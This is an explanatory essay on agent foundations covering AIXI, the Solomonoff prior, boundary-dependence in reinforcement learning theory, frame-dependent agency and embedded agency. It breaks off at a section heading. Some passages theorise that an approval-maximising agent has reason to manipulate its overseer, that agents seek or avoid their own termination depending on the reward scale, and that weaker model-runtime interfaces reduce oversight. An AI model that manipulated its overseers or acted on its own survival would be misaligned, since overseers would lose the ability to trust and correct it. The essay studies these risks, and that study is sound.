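# Describing the world without dividing it into an agent and an environment

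## What does it mean to split the world into an agent and an environment?

The agent-environment split is the assumption that the world divides into an agent that chooses and an environment that responds, and that the two exchange only actions and observations. Most formal theories of rational action begin with it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by collecting rewards, usually draw it as two boxes joined by arrows. Decision theorists rely on a version of it when they treat outcomes as a function of the option someone picks.

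Human beings and computers, though, are physical objects governed by the same laws as everything around them. So some researchers in agent foundations, a small field that studies mathematically what an agent is, want to start by describing the universe without specifying an agent. Others reply that the split between agent and environment is a useful approximation, or that some first-person element remains after every attempt to remove it. Both sides argue from the formulas of the standard picture, so those come first.

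### The loop

A thermostat that controls an electric heater in a room is an example of an agent. An *action* is what the agent outputs at one step, here "on" or "off". An *observation* is what the agent receives back, here a temperature in whole degrees. A *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far, in order. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history. The *environment*, in the technical sense, is a rule that gives an observation for every history and every next action.

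Suppose the thermostat's policy is "on" if the latest reading is below 20 and "off" otherwise, including at the start, when there is no reading yet. The room begins at 19 degrees. Each cycle, it warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if the heater is off.

In cycle 1 the history is empty, so the policy gives "off". The room cools and the reading is 18. In cycle 2 the history is (off, 18), the policy gives "on", and the reading is 19. The next two readings are 20 and 19, and the temperature stays near these values afterward.

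The room's rule covers actions that the thermostat never takes. This thermostat always switches off after a reading of 20, but the rule still specifies that the next reading would be 21 if it switched on. The rule also takes the whole history as input, not just the last reading, so it could also describe a radiator that stays hot for an hour after someone shuts the valve.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the current notation. They write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of actions and $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of percepts, a percept being an observation together with a numerical reward. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ are then functions of these types:

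$$\pi : (\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^* \to \Delta\mathcal{A} \qquad\qquad \nu : (\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^*\times\mathcal{A} \to \Delta\mathcal{E}$$

The star means "any finite sequence of", and $\Delta$ means "probability distributions over", so both rules may involve chance. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter used essentially this set-up in a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a longer treatment, describes the loop as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes, with one machine as the agent and the other as the environment. They share two tapes, one where the agent writes its actions and one where the environment writes its percepts. Each machine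 also has a work tape that the other cannot read or write. Hutter remarks on the symmetry of this arrangement, in which either machine could be called the agent. Reward breaks the symmetry because only the agent is meant to collect it.

### The simplicity prior and AIXI

If the agent knows the environment's rule, it can calculate the best policy. Usually it doesn't know the rule, so it needs a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the possible rules before any evidence comes in. The later arguments rely heavily on one prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s.

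Take a universal Turing machine $U$, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior for a string $x$ is the chance that the output of this procedure begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$, and the shortest of them contributes the most. (The length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ is called the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$.) This gives a *simplicity prior*, in which each extra bit in a hypothesis's description roughly halves its weight. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with roughly a thousandth of the other's weight.

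Description length depends somewhat on the choice of $U$, as it would on the programming language. Hutter notes that changing the machine shifts lengths only by an additive constant. This hardly matters when there is a lot of evidence, but it could determine which of two short hypotheses is initially favored when there is little evidence to separate them.

A theorem of Solomonoff's gives a reason to take this prior seriously. Suppose a computable rule $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits, and someone who doesn't know $\mu$ predicts each bit using $\xi$. The expected squared differences between the probabilities given by $\xi$ and $\mu$, summed over the infinite sequence, are at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, plus a constant. Each extra bit of complexity in $\mu$ raises this bound by about 0.35. Because the total is finite, the probabilities given by $\xi$ must converge to those of $\mu$.

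AIXI is what Hutter got by putting this prior inside a planner. He first defined an agent that maximizes expected reward when it knows the true distribution $\mu$, and then replaced $\mu$ with $\xi$ (hence the name, "AI" plus "xi"). Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole thing in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

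It reads most easily from right to left.

- $q$ is a program, and each $q$ is one hypothesis about the environment. $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its prior weight.
- $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m$ is a condition on $q$. Run on the universal machine with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input, the program must output exactly these observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The sum under this condition is the total weight of all the programs that fit. A program that gets any past percept wrong contributes nothing.
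- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$, the end of the agent's lifetime.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs are the planning. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each $\max$ picks the best action in reply to what has come so far. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose the next action.
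- $\arg\max_{a_k}$ picks out the action that starts the best such plan. AIXI takes it, receives a percept, and does the calculation again.

In a simplified example, AIXI replaces the thermostat, with a lifetime of three cycles and a reward of 1 for each reading of exactly 20. Only two programs exist in this example. The first is 100 bits long and computes the room described above. The second is 103 bits long and computes a room whose heater is wired backwards, so that "on" cools and "off" warms. The first program has eight times the weight of the second.

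If AIXI opens with "on", the first program gives a reading of 20 and, with the best play afterwards, a total reward of 2 (readings 20, 19, 20). The second gives 18 and a best total of 1. The weighted average is 17/9, or about 1.9. If AIXI opens with "off", the two totals swap and the average is 10/9, or about 1.1. So AIXI opens with "on". If the reading is then 18, the first program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum, and from then on AIXI switches the heater off when it wants to warm the room. The real formula does the same calculation over every program. It also covers environments that involve chance, since these are mixtures of deterministic ones.

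*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The guarantee holds more or less by construction, since AIXI maximizes that average. In his 2003 text, Hutter also makes the broader claim that no program could learn significantly faster, which he expects to hold but does not prove.

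AIXI is also uncomputable. A real program can at best produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, with no general way to tell when it has settled. Cruder approximations can run, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. In agent foundations, though, AIXI is mainly used as a reference point because it states completely and exactly what ideal action would be if the world really were split into an agent and an environment.

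### What the picture assumes

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the standard picture with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. The paper describes AIXI as a good theory of agents like Alexei.

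Four assumptions make Alexei's position possible, and all of them are present in the thermostat loop.

- The boundary, meaning the line at which the model stops counting things as agent and starts counting them as environment, is fixed. The modeller draws it before cycle 1 and it stays put.
- The channels are fixed too. The thermostat affects the room through "on" and "off" and the room affects the thermostat through the reading. If the thermostat's circuits give off warmth while they compute, that warmth belongs to neither channel.
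- Nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy. Hutter's private work tapes guarantee this. A fire in the room can enter the model as a run of high readings, but it cannot enter as damage to the rule that turns readings into actions.
- The agent's existence is given. The policy is there at cycle 1 and still there at cycle $m$, and no part of the room's rule explains how a thermostat came to be on the wall.

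Reinforcement learning has put most of its effort into the environment. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but no standard model of an agent. The paper proposes studying agents more closely, which is different from describing the world without them.

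Demski and Garrabrant call agents in theories that make these assumptions "dualistic", and Meulemans and colleagues call them "decoupled". The most common term is *Cartesian*, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body can each exist without the other and that the properties of matter can never fully explain a mind. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, applies the word to any model or procedure that treats the reasoner as separate from the physical universe. He replaces "mind" with the agent's sensory data and "matter" with whatever the agent supposes is causing the data. A Cartesian agent in this sense only has to represent itself and its world as two kinds of thing that exchange signals; it need not be conscious or believe in a soul. The opposite is an *embedded agent*, which is made of the same stuff as its world and follows the same laws.

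### The same room with no agent in it

A *non-Cartesian description* of the universe does not mark any part in advance as the agent. We can describe the thermostat and the room this way.

The thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools, until it touches a contact and closes the heater's circuit. We can describe the state of the whole system by the temperature and whether the contact is open or closed. A single law takes each state to the next. If the contact is closed, the temperature rises by a degree, and if it is open, the temperature falls by a degree. The contact then ends up closed if the new temperature is below 20 and open otherwise. Starting from (19, open), the law gives (18, closed), (19, closed), (20, open), (19, closed), which are the same temperatures the loop produced.

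This description still partly reflects the split, because someone chose to give the contact its own variable. A more thorough description would list the positions and velocities of all the particles in the strip, the wires and the air, and state one law of motion for all of them. A reader could look for a thermostat in that list, as one can look for a hurricane in a table of air pressures, but would have to work out where it is.

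The room's rule in the loop took an action as one of its inputs and had an entry for heating at 20 degrees. That entry answers the question "what if the thermostat had heated anyway?" The single law has no input for an action, and none of its steps ever ends with the contact closed at 20 degrees, so someone first has to say what the question means.

Some descriptions remove only part of the division. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study hold beliefs about "universes". Each universe is one joint law for the agent and its surroundings, instead of a separate rule for each, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. But the sequence it predicts is still sorted into actions and percepts, which means someone has already decided which events in the world are the agent's. This is therefore not yet a non-Cartesian description by the definition above.

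Researchers who disagree about the split usually disagree about whether it is false in a way that matters, or about whether a theory of action can do without it. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. The split might be false but harmless, like a road map's assumption that the earth is flat. Or it might cause serious problems, and every theory of choice might still need it.

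## Is there a fact about where the agent ends?

A program controls a mechanical finger in front of two buttons. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1, and pressing the right button gives 0. The program sends a command, "left" or "right", to a motor that moves the finger. The motor is faulty and reverses one command in ten. What is the best this agent could do?

If the motor belongs to the environment, the agent's actions are commands. Commanding "left" gives an average reward of 0.9 and commanding "right" gives 0.1, so the best achievable value is 0.9. If the motor belongs to the agent, the agent's actions are presses, and the best achievable value is 1 because pressing left always gives a reward of 1.

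Suppose the program always commands "left". It earns 0.9 on average wherever we draw the boundary, because moving the boundary doesn't change anything physical. But the program is playing perfectly if we count the motor as part of the environment, whereas if we count it as part of the agent, the agent presses the wrong button a tenth of the time and falls 0.1 short of its optimum.

The size of the disagreement depends on how often the motor reverses a command. If it reverses a fraction $\delta < 1/2$ of commands, the two optimal values are $1-\delta$ and $1$. If it reverses only one command in a million, the choice of where the agent ends makes almost no difference.

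### What moves when the boundary moves

In reinforcement learning, the same ambiguity affects the theorems. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts from the common practice of shrinking a video game's high-resolution screens before feeding them to a neural network. The shrinking can count as the last step of the environment or the first step of the agent, and the network receives the same input either way.

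The theory, however, uses functions of the *state*. The optimal value function $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with each later reward discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. For two screens that look identical once shrunk, $Q^\star$ may differ if the state is the full screen, but not if the state is the shrunken screen. An algorithm for learning $Q^\star$ therefore has a different target depending on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment.

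The optimal policy and its value also change with the boundary. A fixed policy's expected return from the start of the task stays the same, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. The program with the faulty motor therefore earns 0.9 under both descriptions.

Performance guarantees change too. Jiang's smallest example has a learner with only one action available and only one prediction it can make, which is that the action pays 0.5. There are two ways to describe its situation:

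- *Two contexts.* Contexts A and B come up equally often. The action pays 1 in A and 0 in B, and the learner can't tell them apart.
- *One context.* The action pays 1 or 0 with equal chance.

The learner gets the same data and does the same thing in both. A standard result puts a floor under the value $v^{\hat\pi}$ of the policy it learns:

$$v^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; v^\star - 2\sqrt{C\,(\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

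Here $v^\star$ is the optimal value, which is 0.5. $C$ measures how well the data cover the available actions, and it is 1 because there is only one action. $\epsilon$ is the error from fitting to limited data, and we can set it to 0. $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared gap between the true reward function and the closest function the learner can represent.

In the one-context description, the true reward function is 0.5. The learner can represent that exactly, so the guarantee is 0.5. In the two-context description, the true values are 1 and 0, and the learner's prediction is off by 0.5 in each context. So $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is 0.25 and the guarantee is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$. Rewards are never negative, so any policy would meet that guarantee.

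Jiang proves that ordinary data can't, in general, reveal which description is right. In a long list of contexts, each with a reward of 0 or 1, the rewards might be fresh coin flips, or they might come from a fixed table filled in at random beforehand. If no context appears twice, the two cases produce lists that look the same. For any finite sample size, some problems have so many contexts that no algorithm can tell the two cases apart much better than by guessing.

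Someone who could reset the world could run the same context again and see whether the reward changed. But resetting also requires a boundary between what is restored and what isn't. Restoring a computer's whole memory, including the state of its random number generator, makes the same thing happen every time, while repeating only the same actions and observations may not.

Jiang calls the extreme version "boundary 0". All the randomness in the problem moves into a hidden starting state, after which the environment is deterministic. For the faulty motor, the starting state would list the commands the motor will reverse. The optimal policy reads the list, commands "right" whenever a reversal is due, and earns 1. No real program could do this, because it couldn't see the list.

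This can matter in practice when one program learns by imitating another. Suppose a game ends with a coin flip for a prize, and the player's earlier moves raise the chance of winning it. Jiang rewrites the flip as a random jump to one of two final states, each with its own winning button. An expert that can see which state it has reached always wins, so it has no reason to make good moves earlier. A learner that can't tell the final states apart gains nothing by copying the expert.

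### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the boundary

Jiang's remedy is a new analysis of an existing algorithm, Fitted Q-Iteration. The algorithm works from a fixed set of records, each giving a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It starts from an arbitrary function $f_1$. In each later round it computes a target for every record,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} f_{i-1}(s',a'),$$

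and chooses, from a fixed class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, the one that fits the targets best by least squares. After $k$ rounds it takes whichever action the last function rates highest.

None of these steps depends on the boundary, because each record contributes a number $f(s,a)$ that is the same whether the shrinking happened inside or outside the agent. But the usual proof that the algorithm works does depend on the boundary. It assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains a function that gives the true average target for every individual state and action, and the boundary determines what those states are.

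Jiang's condition is weaker. For each $f$ in the class, some $g$ in the class must have the same average as the target under every distribution of situations that the learner's possible policies could produce. This $g$ may be wrong about individual states if the errors cancel in those averages.

But least squares can miss a function that is right on average. Suppose two equally common contexts both give a reward of 0.5, and the learner can predict either "1 and 0" or "0.6 and 0.6". The first has the correct average, but least squares picks the second because its mean squared error is 0.01 instead of 0.25. So Jiang also requires that any other function's extra squared error equal its mean squared distance from $g$, which ensures that least squares can find $g$.

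With these assumptions, and a matching one about how well the data cover the possible situations, the guarantee becomes

$$v^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; v^{\pi_{f^\star}} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\sqrt{C\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^k V_{\max}\right)$$

where $f^\star$ is a function in the class that the averaged update leaves unchanged, $\pi_{f^\star}$ is the policy that follows it, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The penalty shrinks with better fits and more rounds. The optimal value $v^\star$ no longer appears. The comparison is now with a policy that the learner could represent. In the example with one action, the same approach gives a guarantee of 0.5 under both descriptions.

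The analysis works because it holds the class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ fixed, and one could object that by fixing it we implicitly choose which part of the system is the learner. Similarly, in the motor example, if we compared the program only with other programs that send commands, we would get 0.9 wherever we put the motor, but only because we had drawn a boundary around the program. I think the objection is fair, although a boundary around a class of functions is much easier to defend than one somewhere between a screen and a network.

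Jiang doesn't want theorists to give up boundary-dependent proofs. They make stronger assumptions, which makes the mathematics easier.

### Does a thermostat count as an agent?

Jiang assumes there is an agent and asks where it ends. Whether a system is an agent at all may also depend on an observer's choices. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues remark that questions about the boundary are hard to study in general because the field has no standard model of an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that each requires a prior commitment from the observer. They call the set of four commitments a *reference frame*.

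- **The system is an individual.** Someone has to say what is part of it. The physicist Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as an object in the surroundings, depending on the activity.
- **It is the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall falls over because a wrecking ball hits it. There is a formal method for finding agents in a causal model, but its answer depends on which variables the modeller included.
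- **It has a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior at all. To rule out silly goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
- **It adapts.** A thermostat that switches on below 20 degrees changes its output when its input changes. It also follows one rule forever. Whether it adapts depends on whether the observer is looking for changes in the output or changes in the rule.

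Agency requires all four, so whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame. An observer who counts only changes in the rule will conclude that an ordinary thermostat is not an agent.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument, and they acknowledge that they give no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof. They show fairly convincingly that the answer for the same system can depend on the frame, but it doesn't follow that all frames are equally good. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, yet they also discuss choosing frames by how well they help us predict and explain, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests. If that worked, the choice would be much less arbitrary.

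The comparison with physics is also weaker than the name suggests. An object's speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists have an exact rule for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has such a rule for agency. Jiang takes a small step toward one by describing which quantities change with the boundary and which don't.

In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, jbkjr (2021) similarly concluded that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that this is true of any claim that one thing "is" another. I find the reply persuasive. Geographers study mountains even though no exact fact settles where a mountain ends, so the lack of an exact fact can't by itself be a reason to stop talking about agents. What matters is whether some boundaries are better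 than others, and why.

### A boundary that only exists from far away

One answer treats the boundary as a product of abstraction, and the easiest way to see it is with stars. A star is a vast amount of churning plasma. To predict how a distant star will move, an astronomer needs almost none of that detail, only the star's total mass, its momentum and the position of its center of mass. If $X$ is the detailed state of one star, $Y$ the detailed state of another, and $S$ the summary of both, then approximately

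$$P(X,Y\mid S) \approx P(X\mid S)\,P(Y\mid S)$$

Once we know the summaries of the two stars, we can learn almost nothing more about the details of one from the details of the other. The astronomer can build a working coarse model by replacing each star with a single point that has a mass, even though no such points exist in the plasma.

The proposal divides the world into the system, the things far away from it, and everything noisy in between. The noise wipes out most of the detail traveling in each direction. An *action* is whatever information about the system still matters far away, and an *observation* is whatever information about the distant world still matters to the system. In the thermostat example, whether the heater is on makes a difference to someone reading upstairs, but the exact positions of the atoms in the metal strip don't. There is a fairly good boundary at the level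 of rooms and heaters, even though there is none at the level of atoms.

Surprisingly, an agent in this account can be wrong about its own observations, which it receives exactly in the standard loop. This is because an observation here is a summary of the distant world, and there is noise between that summary and the system.

The account also explains why some changes to the boundary matter more than others. It makes little difference whether a person begins at the eye or at the optic nerve, because both carry much the same information about distant objects. A wire that transmits commands without error can likewise go on either side of the boundary, but the faulty motor can't, because its errors affect the payout. On the output side, a natural place for the boundary is around whatever the agent treats as under its control when it plans, which for a driver might include the car.

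The approximation fails when the details it leaves out affect the outcome. For example, two stars that pass close to each other raise tides in each other, which point masses can't represent. Programmers say an abstraction "leaks" when low-level details of a running program become visible from outside. A thermostat leaks in the same sense if its circuits warm the room.

This gives a reason to prefer some boundaries, which the argument from frames doesn't. But what counts as "far away" depends on the available instruments, since a sensor that can read voltages inside a chip from across the room makes those details available at that distance. The application to agents is also informal, and no theorem establishes how much detail can leak before the split stops being useful. A later section covers two more formal tools. Markov blankets locate a boundary in the statistics of a system, and Cartesian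 frames describe the different ways of dividing one world into an agent and an environment.

### The split as a useful fiction

Participants in an exchange on the same forum agreed that the boundary is in our descriptions, not in the world, but they disagreed about what follows. The critics argued that it makes no sense to imagine moving "the same agent" from one world to another, because an agent can't exist without its environment and its atoms are too entangled with everything around them.

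The defenders pointed out that engineers do this all the time in reinforcement learning, where the same policy can run in many simulated environments. There is also a theorem that if an experimenter can vary the environment at will and watch what the agent does in each one, they can recover the agent's reward function, up to a change of scale and zero point. The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and that the states and actions are finite in number and the same in every environment.

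The theorem counters the claim that the separation is impossible. It is less useful for a system whose inputs and outputs aren't already marked, because the experimenter needs to know what the states and actions are before starting.

A simpler defense is that the question "what is this system trying to achieve?" has to be about some system. Without a boundary, the question becomes what the whole universe is trying to achieve, which nobody knows how to answer. A defender could therefore draw one boundary, work out which goals fit the behavior, then repeat this with other boundaries and see which conclusions stay the same. Jiang did something similar with guarantees.

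The critics' better argument was about fragility. Game theory, for example, gives each player a list of the other players, but a real machine would have to work out which parts of its surroundings count as players, and it might get this wrong in strange ways. One critic suggested using strategies that don't need to identify anyone, such as "Pavlov", which repeats its last move if things went well and changes it otherwise.

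A more detailed model of the loop shows what the fiction can do. It has four kinds of thing: environmental states $E$, observations $O$, the agent's internal states $I$ and actions $A$. Four maps connect them:

$$\text{decide}: I \to A \qquad \text{execute}: E\times A \to \Delta E$$
$$\text{observe}: E\times A \to \Delta O \qquad \text{orient}: O\times I \to \Delta I$$

At each step, the agent's internal state determines an action, the action changes the environment, the environment produces an observation, and the observation changes the internal state.

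With these types we can ask what an agent's goal is *about*. An agent that values states of the environment might try to fill the world with paperclips. One that values observations would do just as well in a convincing virtual reality, and one that values its own internal states could rewire itself. The goal might also concern the *decide* map, as when an agent tries to follow the decision rule a human overseer would approve of most. This agent has no direct reason to manipulate the overseer, who would reject an openly manipulative rule, although it could still adopt a rule that only looks safe. An agent that instead picks whichever action will get the most approval does have a reason to manipulate the overseer.

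These distinctions are useful to anyone worried about how an AI system might misbehave, but they are hard to state without a boundary between agent and environment, and they last only as long as that boundary does. If an agent came to regard itself as the whole universe, a preference about its own decision rule would become a preference about the state of the world, and the safer kind of agent would turn into the more dangerous kind. It is mildly encouraging that people carried on much as before after discovering that they are made of atoms, but that is only one example, and people's goals weren't written in terms of $E$, $O$, $I$ and $A$.

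### A boundary that engineers build

In some AI systems, the line is built into the software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that consist of a language model, trained mainly to predict text, and an ordinary program around it called the runtime. When the model writes a request, such as one for a web search, the runtime runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. The runtime also controls which tools are available, what is kept in the model's memory, when to retry and when to stop. The "Cartesian cut" is the interface between the model and the runtime.

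This division is inside the product, so it isn't the agent-environment split in the usual sense, and the paper claims no metaphysical meaning for it. But like the motor, it raises the question of whether, when a runtime garbles a model's request, the mistake is the agent's or the environment's.

According to the paper, dividing the agent from its environment has advantages. Text written by people contains solutions and procedures that an agent would otherwise have to discover by trial and error, so a model trained on it starts out quite competent. Developers can hand calculations to tools that they can test separately. Because every request passes through the interface, they can also log requests, block them or limit how often they happen.

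The same interface also has drawbacks. Small changes to the format of a prompt or a tool description can change the agent's behavior even when the task stays the same, which the paper calls wrapper sensitivity. A model may look weaker than it is because its runtime is poor, and then seem to improve suddenly when someone fixes the runtime. The interface is also a bottleneck because anything that affects control has to become text before it can cross, whereas in a brain, signals such as arousal and error are continuously available to the circuits that choose actions. The text may also be unreliable, since a model's written explanation of its reasoning need not match the computation that produced its answer.

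Developers can respond by keeping the cut strong and leaving the authority to act with people, or by training the model to do more of the runtime's work. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts a drift toward the latter, as training on the results of actions teaches models when to use tools, stop or recover from errors. That should make agents more robust, but it leaves fewer places where someone outside can inspect or stop them. The paper presents no new experiments and leaves open which design will win. I think it is most useful here for observing that engineers can choose how strong a boundary is, and that a weaker one gives them less oversight.

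### Where the defense runs out

The defense deals well with the complaint that physics contains no boundary. Physics contains no point-mass stars either, yet astronomers successfully model stars that way. The defense also partly answers the complaint that every result depends on an arbitrary line, because some results don't depend on it, and others depend on it only slightly when the parts near the line are reliable. Supporters of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory discussed later, must also concede something, since one of its theorems recovers, as a special case, hypotheses that assume the split between agent and environment.

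This work has less to offer when nobody has marked the inputs and outputs. None of it turns the sensible rule "choose the boundary that predicts best" into a procedure that someone could apply to an unfamiliar physical system. The approximation may also get worse as agents become more capable. Noise hides a thermostat's inner details from the rest of the room, and vice versa, partly because nothing in the room is trying to exploit them. A capable agent might find the channels its designers left out of the model.

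Moreover, almost all of the defense concerns people who use the split to describe something other than themselves. An astronomer who sees two stars approaching each other can stop treating them as point masses and switch to a better model. AIXI can't make this kind of switch, because every hypothesis it considers is a program that takes its actions as input and returns percepts. The boundary is therefore part of everything it can believe, including about itself.

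## What does an agent that assumes the split get wrong about itself?

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways.

- She has no well-defined input and output channels.
- She is smaller than her environment.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

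These features overlap. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. Her world is much larger than she is, so it can contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which outputs are hers. AIXI, the ideal agent that plans over every computable environment, has none of the four features. Something like AIXI running on a physical machine would therefore have a mistaken picture of itself.

### Damage and death

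Suppose a close approximation of AIXI controls the heater, and the computer it runs on is in the room being heated. Critics worry that the agent might drop an anvil on that computer to see what happens.

The worry comes from AIXI's planning formula, which has a "max" at every future step, so every plan assumes that AIXI will still be choosing its actions perfectly. The hypotheses can't correct this assumption, because none of them affects how AIXI selects its actions. A hypothesis can predict what the thermometer will read after the anvil falls, but it can't predict that AIXI will be worse at planning.

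AIXI can represent one kind of ending, however. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the shortfall is

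$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)$$

Death here means that no further percept arrives, so the agent never acts again. For an agent that maximizes reward, this is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, so whether it seeks or avoids death depends on where 0 falls in the range of possible rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment tries to stay alive. If they run from −1 to 0, it tries to die, because no reward it could get by living is higher than 0. The second range is the first with 1 subtracted from every reward, a change that normally makes no difference to what an agent does.

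AIXI also becomes too confident that it will survive. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and predict the same percepts, except that one includes a 10% chance of death in every cycle. Each cycle that AIXI survives cuts the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by a tenth. After 50 cycles, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle has fallen from 5% to about 0.05%. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate goes to zero along the history AIXI experiences, whatever the true risk is. The estimate can stay high for actions AIXI hasn't taken, so AIXI might still avoid the anvil.

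Damage that changes the agent without ending it is harder to represent. Suppose an engineer holds a magnet against the computer for an hour, which makes it output "off" regardless of what it calculates. The history then contains a long run of "off" actions. AIXI's hypotheses take actions as given and predict only percepts, so they don't account for why the actions were all "off". AIXI learns that the room cools when the heater is off, but learns nothing about the magnet's effect on its output.

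One proposed fix is for AIXI to ignore the recorded actions and recalculate what it would have chosen, given the percepts. It finds that it would have chosen "on", yet the room cooled. AIXI can learn a program that explains this, in which "on" has the effect of "off" near a magnet. This version provably does as well as ordinary AIXI would if the interference were part of the environment. The fix moves the boundary inward, much like counting the faulty motor as part of the environment. After some harmless tampering, an agent with this fix could infer that an anvil would permanently stop its choices from having their effects.

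The proof assumes that the interference changes only the output, but an anvil would also disrupt the calculation. The fix also doesn't obviously help with upgrades. AIXI already plans as if it will calculate perfectly at every future step, so a faster processor can't improve its plans.

Defenders of AIXI also point out that people who believed in immaterial souls mostly looked after their bodies. But those people felt pain, which gave them a reason to avoid injury whatever they believed about souls. Engineers could give a robot a similar signal by lowering its reward whenever its body is at risk, though they would have to anticipate the risks themselves.

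### An agent larger than its world

To use a hypothesis as AIXI does, an agent has to compute what the hypothesis predicts and compare that with what happened. A complete hypothesis about Emmy's world includes Emmy. To run it, she would have to compute everything she computes, including this run, and everything that happens in the rest of the world, using only her own memory and time. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, an agent can't fit inside its own head. So the true hypothesis about her world is not among those she can use.

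A short program can generate an enormous world, so Emmy could perhaps write the correct laws of physics and the starting state on one sheet of paper. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, but a standard Bayesian reasoner also knows all the consequences of each hypothesis. Without knowing those consequences, Emmy can't tell how much probability the correct laws gave to her latest observation, so she can't tell how much to raise or lower her confidence in them.

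AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never runs out of memory. But all of its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them matches a world that contains AIXI.

The assumption that the true world has positive prior probability is called *realizability*. Part of Bayesian reasoning works without it. If a hypothesis has prior probability $p$, the reasoner's total logarithmic prediction loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most $\log(1/p)$. So AIXI's prior predicts nearly as well, in total, as any computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world.

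A reasoner can also keep changing its mind forever when none of the hypotheses it considers is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The reasoner will at some point be almost certain that the coin favors heads, and later almost certain that it favors tails, and it will keep switching however many flips it sees.

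Without realizability, a reasoner may also have badly calibrated probabilities or wrong beliefs about what causes what. All existing proofs that AIXI or its variants *act* well, as opposed to predicting well, assume realizability. According to Demski and Garrabrant, nobody knows whether AIXI would act well without it.

More memory wouldn't always solve the problem. Suppose someone maps a road that is still being built, and the builders will look at the map and build something different. No map of the road can be accurate, however large it is, because the map is part of the world it describes and changes what gets built. An embedded agent's predictions have the same problem whenever something in its world can read them and act differently in response.

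### Copies and parts

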